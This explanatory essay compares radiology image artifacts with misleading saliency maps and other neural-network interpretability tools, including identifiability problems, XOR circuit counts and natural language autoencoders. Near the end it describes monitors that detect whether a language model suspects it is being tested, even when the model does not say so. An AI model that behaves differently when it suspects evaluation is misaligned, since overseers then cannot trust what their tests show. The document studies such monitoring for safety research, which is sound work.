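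Warnings may work better for saliency maps than for graphs. A bar that is twice as tall still looks twice as tall after a warning, whereas the error with a saliency map lies more in the conclusion than in what the reader sees, and knowledge may correct a conclusion more easily. But warnings may also work worse for saliency maps, because they often give the reader nothing to check, as the nearly identical watermark maps from different networks showed. A reader who has been warned about a truncated graph can check the numbers on its axis.

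### Better discrimination or general distrust

A course can make people accept fewer misleading maps in two ways. They may learn to tell misleading maps from sound ones, which is better **discrimination**. Or they may become less willing to accept any map, which is **general distrust**. The measure $d'$, used earlier for tumour detection, captures discrimination. A second measure captures the tendency to accept or reject:

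$$c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

In both measures, $H$ is now the share of sound maps that a reader accepts and $F$ the share of misleading maps that the reader accepts, with $z$ as before. A negative $c$ means the reader leans towards accepting maps, and a positive $c$ towards rejecting them. The following figures are invented.

| Reader | Sound maps accepted | Misleading maps accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
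|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After, with general distrust | 60% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| After, with better discrimination | 80% | 37% | 1.17 | −0.25 |

In both outcomes, the reader rejects 63 per cent of misleading maps, up from 40 per cent. A test with only misleading maps would therefore make the two courses look equally successful. With general distrust, however, the reader also rejects twice as many sound maps as before, and $d'$ does not improve.

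The trial with the biased model shows how easily general distrust could improve scores in a study. Compared with working without AI, clinicians with heat maps gained 4.4 points with the standard model and lost 9.1 with the biased one. Each model supplied half of the advice, so the average loss was about 2.4 points. A course that persuaded clinicians to ignore the AI completely would have removed this loss without teaching them anything about heat maps. Ignoring the AI would be the better policy only if the biased model supplied more than about a third of the advice. This calculation is possible only because the researchers reported each model's results separately.

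In Kaur's survey, people with more experience of machine learning had less confidence in the explanations and the models, and gave lower ratings for readiness. They may have found the faults, or they may have been more sceptical of everything. The survey can't show which, because every version of the data contained planted faults. A low rating was therefore always justified, and a participant who distrusted all models would have looked like an expert. A version with clean data and a sound model would have shown whether experienced people could also recognise when nothing was wrong.

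A trial of artifact training therefore needs matched pairs of misleading and sound maps, like those proposed for the course, and at least three groups. One group would receive no teaching, one would only read a warning that saliency maps can mislead, and one would take the course. If the warning lowers acceptance of all maps and the course lowers it only for misleading ones, the course has taught readers to tell the two apart. If both groups perform alike, the warning works as well as the course and costs much less.

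Several other measurements would help to interpret the result:

- **Use of correct advice.** Distrustful readers will also reject good advice when it comes with an unusual map. Readers who discriminate better should use it at least as often as before.
- **Confidence in each answer.** General distrust should lower confidence in all maps by a similar amount. Discrimination should lower it mainly for the misleading ones.
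- **Choice of check.** A reader who suspects a padding frame should propose adding a margin to the picture. "These maps are unreliable" is a reason for distrust, but it does not identify the problem with this particular map.
- **Response to the check.** When an intervention confirms that the network uses the marked region, a discriminating reader should accept this. Someone who continues to reject the map has become hard to persuade even with good evidence.

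Readers' ratings of their trust in saliency maps can't replace these measurements, because either outcome could lower the ratings. A lower rating also isn't necessarily bad, since some maps do need testing before anyone can interpret them.

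## Where the comparison with radiology fails

The newborn's CT scan could settle the radiologists' doubt because there was a fact to find, namely whether blood lay under the skull. Doctors can miss such facts, for example when a biopsy needle misses a tumour. But the fact exists whether or not anyone finds it, so surgery, pathology and a second scan are all ways to check the same thing.

A neural network is far more open to inspection than a patient's body, because anyone with the model file can read every weight and record every number the network computes. But several incompatible explanations of how those numbers produce the answer may fit them equally well, and re-examining the same numbers won't show which is right.

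### Several explanations that all fit

Statisticians call a quantity **identifiable** if the available evidence can single out one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, such as "What would the output be if this neuron were off?", and measures its average error:

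$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

For each question $q$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation, and $D$ is the size of the difference between the two answers. The average is over the questions the researcher chose. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

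The paper's smallest example is a network with two internal nodes, A and B. Both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. In medical terms, suppose A detects a shadow on the lung and B detects a hospital's marker, and that every pneumonia X-ray in the data has both while no healthy one has either. A researcher tests each explanation by switching off the nodes it leaves out. If half the X-rays show pneumonia, the results are as follows.

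| Explanation | Wrong answers on ordinary X-rays | Predicted output for a healthy patient, A forced to 1 | Predicted output for a healthy patient, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses A alone | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| The network uses B alone | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| The network uses A and B | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| The network uses neither | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Actual output of the network | | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary X-rays, three of the four explanations fit perfectly. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple. A researcher who first switches off the marker detector will see no change and conclude that the network relies on the lung, while one who starts with the lung detector will conclude that it relies on the marker. The difference matters if a hospital puts the marker on every X-ray, because the network would then call every patient ill.

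The paper's term for this is overdetermination, meaning that the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. It mainly affects methods that switch parts of a network on and off. Underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observed inputs, outputs and activity, is a bigger problem for attribution methods and probes. Researchers can reduce underspecification by narrowing the kinds of explanation they accept, but overdetermination requires more thorough interventions, like those in the last two columns of the table.

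### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

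The team searched in the two directions researchers commonly take. They first looked for every circuit (a part of the network) that gave all the right answers on its own, and for every consistent way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 readings in total. In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose activity matched each algorithm's steps, even when they swapped in activity from other inputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

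A single neuron can be read as several different logic functions, depending on the threshold above which it counts as "on". Suppose it responds to the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 with 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.2 it looks like an OR gate, with 0.5 it copies the first input, and with 0.8 it is an AND gate. The responses alone give no reason to prefer one of these thresholds, and the number of possible readings multiplies across neurons, provided the choices are consistent with one another.

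The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the second rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

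These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one nearly inactive neuron count separately. This does not affect the finding that two different algorithms both matched perfectly. How far the result extends to large models is also uncertain. The team trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

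### What exact reruns can settle

Researchers can change one part of a network, keep everything else the same, and rerun it as often as they like, which a doctor can't do with a patient's artery. In the example with the lung and the marker, forcing A and then B to 1 eliminates every explanation except the correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that if some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions about new interventions may not narrow the set of perfect explanations, but it never brings a rejected one back.

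Radiology has no equivalent of this advantage, but using it requires knowing which interventions to try. The choice is obvious in a network with two nodes. In a large model, however, the backup pathways may be active only for some inputs, and finding the interventions that expose them is an open problem. The XOR study's second search used interventions and still left two possible algorithms.

The wording of a claim therefore matters more than it does in radiology. Anyone can measure how much the output changes when a component is switched off and get the same answer, but the question of whether that component is where the network does the job may have several answers. If two explanations survive every test, the paper recommends reporting both instead of only the one the researcher found first.

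It is reasonable to accept rival explanations of a network as long as they keep making the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues compare such rivals to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Some researchers are therefore untroubled by a second explanation if it works equally well for predicting and controlling the network. But the explanations "lung alone" and "marker alone" make the same predictions for every X-ray in the training data and different ones at the next hospital, which is usually where someone wants to use the explanation.

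### Regions drawn by radiologists

Since nobody has a reference picture of what a network relied on, researchers have often borrowed one from medicine. In the best-known example, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays, and researchers compared these regions with maps from seven attribution methods. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human benchmark. Harvard Medical School titled its article on the study *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

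One of the study's measures was the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}$$

where $M$ is the area that the map marks and $R$ is the area that the radiologist outlined. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The radiologists' outline is good evidence of where the disease is. It is not evidence of what the network used. If a network recognises pneumonia by a hospital's marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker and score 0. An unfaithful map that highlights the lung will score well. A low score also can't show whether the network relied on the wrong region or the map misrepresented a network that relied on the right one.

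The gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse resolution could explain part of this. Suppose each cell of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, and a nodule of 10 by 10 pixels lies inside one cell. Even if the map correctly marks only that cell, the IoU is just 100/1,024, or about 0.10.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* also reports that Grad-CAM's maps were better placed when the network was more confident. This may be because confident answers tend to rest on visible disease. But in some networks a low class score also means a weak map, in which small fluctuations have more influence on the peak, and this could also produce the correlation.

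The comparison is still useful when doctors want to know whether a map will help them find an abnormality. A doctor who uses a map only as a pointer doesn't need to know how the network works, so radiologists' outlines are the right standard for that use. The outlines can also show a researcher which part of the image to cover when testing the network itself, but the standard in that test is the network's behaviour, not the outline.

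### Errors that look like tissue

Most scanner artifacts in the catalogue have a recognisable appearance, such as evenly spaced lines or a rim on one side of an organ. Many unfaithful saliency maps have no such sign, as the watermarks on cats and dogs showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers altered inputs so that the attribution map changed arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same.

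Radiology is losing some of this advantage because neural networks now help to produce the scans. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner skips some measurements, but a conventional calculation then produces an image with visible faults, such as blur or ghost copies. A network trained on earlier scans instead fills the gaps with what usually accompanies the measurements it has, and the result can look like a complete scan.

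Suppose two neighbouring pixels should have brightness 8 and 2 because the first contains a small lesion, and the shortened scan measures only their sum, which is 10. A network trained mainly on healthy tissue, where neighbours are alike, may reconstruct them as 5 and 5, and the lesion disappears. A network trained on many scans with bright spots may do the reverse and turn a healthy 5 and 5 into 8 and 2. Both pictures agree perfectly with the measurement. In general, if $x$ is the true picture and $A$ stands for the measurements that the scanner takes, then

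$$A(x+n)=Ax \quad\text{whenever}\quad An=0$$

so the scan can't reveal whether the structure $n$ is present. This is the same identifiability problem that affects explanations of networks, except that here the patient's body does settle which picture is right.

Similarly, a CT scan taken with a low dose of X-rays is grainy, and a network that removes the grain may also remove a faint spot of about the same size. The resulting picture looks cleaner than the data justify. A trained reader can recognise ringing by the bands it leaves beside an edge, but invented tissue has the texture of real tissue because the network learned that texture from real scans.

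A radiologist who doubts a finding in such a picture can ask for a conventional reconstruction of the same data. If the finding is still visible among the blur, the network probably didn't add it. If it isn't visible, it may still be real, because the conventional picture may be too poor to show it. A new scan that includes the skipped measurements is a stronger check. In the example, measuring the difference between the two pixels gives 6, and since they sum to 10, they must be 8 and 2. Running the same network on the same data again doesn't help, because it would repeat the error. Radiologists also need to know which pictures came from such a network, as they may not be able to tell by looking.

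Even with older scanners, an image's appearance was often only a reason to check further, as with the newborn's supposed bleed. The habit of predicting how an artifact will respond to a change carries over to saliency maps. Readers will need it more often there, because fewer of the maps look suspicious.

### Methods that change within months

The chemical shift between fat and water is the same in every patient and every MRI scanner. A radiologist who learned twenty years ago how it affects an image can still use that knowledge. Neural network researchers have no such constants, and the leading teams have recently changed both their aims and their tools.

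In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these work together, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss what matters.

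Individual tools can change even faster. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out concepts from the activity in a model's middle layers. It uses tables of slopes that show how later activity responds to earlier activity, averaged over many positions in many texts. Other researchers then produced the R-lens, which computes the slopes differently. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had presented a third version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. A course on the J-lens would therefore have needed two revisions before its first students could take a delayed test.

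Knowledge of older artifacts would have helped those students, though. The J-lens worked less well because some positions contributed very noisy slopes to the average, and noise is also the main defect of plain gradient maps. The R-lens and the J++ lens use layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that highlighted the watermark in networks that had never learned to use it. This is a reason to test the lenses for the same fault, though it doesn't show that they have it. The J++ lens also filters out words that appear to be spurious, which makes its output tidier but could remove a warning sign.

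Not everyone changes methods as quickly as the large AI companies. Grad-CAM dates from 2016 and the plain gradient map from 2013, and the MICCAI tutorial of 2026 teaches both. Readers of medical imaging papers will see the same grids, blobs and blank areas for years. The catalogue of visual patterns will go out of date sooner for people who study the newest language models, because much of what they now read is not a picture.

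### When the explanation is text

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one such tool. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers at one position in the model under study, and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards both for accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as

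$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the recovered activation}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

An FVE of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the mean. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. To get readable text, the team first trains both models on summaries written by another language model.

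The descriptions have led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker, despite the English question. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples that paired an English translation of the question with an answer in the original language.

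The descriptions also contain invented claims. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a specific source that was not in the passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were correct, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about a person or other named thing and 24 per cent of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring positions in the text. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and repeated points, and check what they find with other methods.

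#### False descriptions that score well

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether a good recovery score is evidence of a true description. The experimenters trained two NLAs on the activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries of the texts and the other from deliberately false ones.

| Starting summaries | FVE after training | True claims at the start | True claims after training |
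|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs recovered the activity almost equally well, although more than 99 per cent of the second one's claims were false. Training for better recovery made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate. As with the XOR network, very different accounts can fit the same activity about equally well, so the recovery score can't show which one is true.

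This may be because even the false summaries usually included the correct last word of the text. An NLA trained on only the part of the summary about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the recovery may depend on a small, true part of each description. The experiment used an older model and a fifth of the usual training texts. Descriptions from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 contained far more true claims than those from either of these NLAs, but its FVE was only 0.61, a further sign that truer descriptions don't always give better recovery.

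Training did remove content that was merely irrelevant. In another experiment, every starting summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to recover anything. But a false statement that varies with the text can survive, because the second model can learn what it stands for.

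#### Catalogue entries for text

Grids, frames and blank areas have no counterpart in a written description, so the visual patterns themselves are of no use here. The form of a catalogue entry still works:

| Pattern | Appearance | Failed assumption | Mimic | Action that tells them apart | Remedy and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | A precise name or quotation | Every detail comes from the model's activity | A detail that the model has registered | Look for it in the input and in descriptions of neighbouring positions | Read only for themes, which gives up detail |
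| Topic taken for belief | Mentions of tests or graders | A concept in the description is something the model believes about its situation | A model that suspects a test | See whether the conversation itself is about tests | Compare with ordinary conversations, which takes many transcripts |
| Inherited style | Short paragraphs with headings, whatever the input | The order of the text reflects the order of the computation | A model that reasons in separate steps | Train another NLA from summaries in a different style | Ignore the layout, which may hide real structure |

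Text has an advantage over a heat map because a reader can check its claims about the input in seconds, without running the network. But in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice more readily when it came with a written explanation. A fluent sentence about what a model "thinks" may be even harder to doubt than a highlighted area on an X-ray.

Researchers often cannot check the most important claims against a record. For example, Anthropic uses NLAs to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested even when it doesn't write this. No record of the model's beliefs exists to compare with the NLAs' descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation and predicted what should happen. The descriptions mentioned a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made an evaluation more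 realistic. These changes appeared even where the model had written almost nothing about a test.

This is the same kind of evidence as swapping the encoding directions of an MRI scanner, but it is weaker because a more realistic scenario also changes the words the model reads. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions illustrate the problem. They led to descriptions that counted as suspicion of a test, but in both sessions the user and the model were discussing how to design evaluations, so the descriptions may have reported the topic of the conversation rather than a belief about it.
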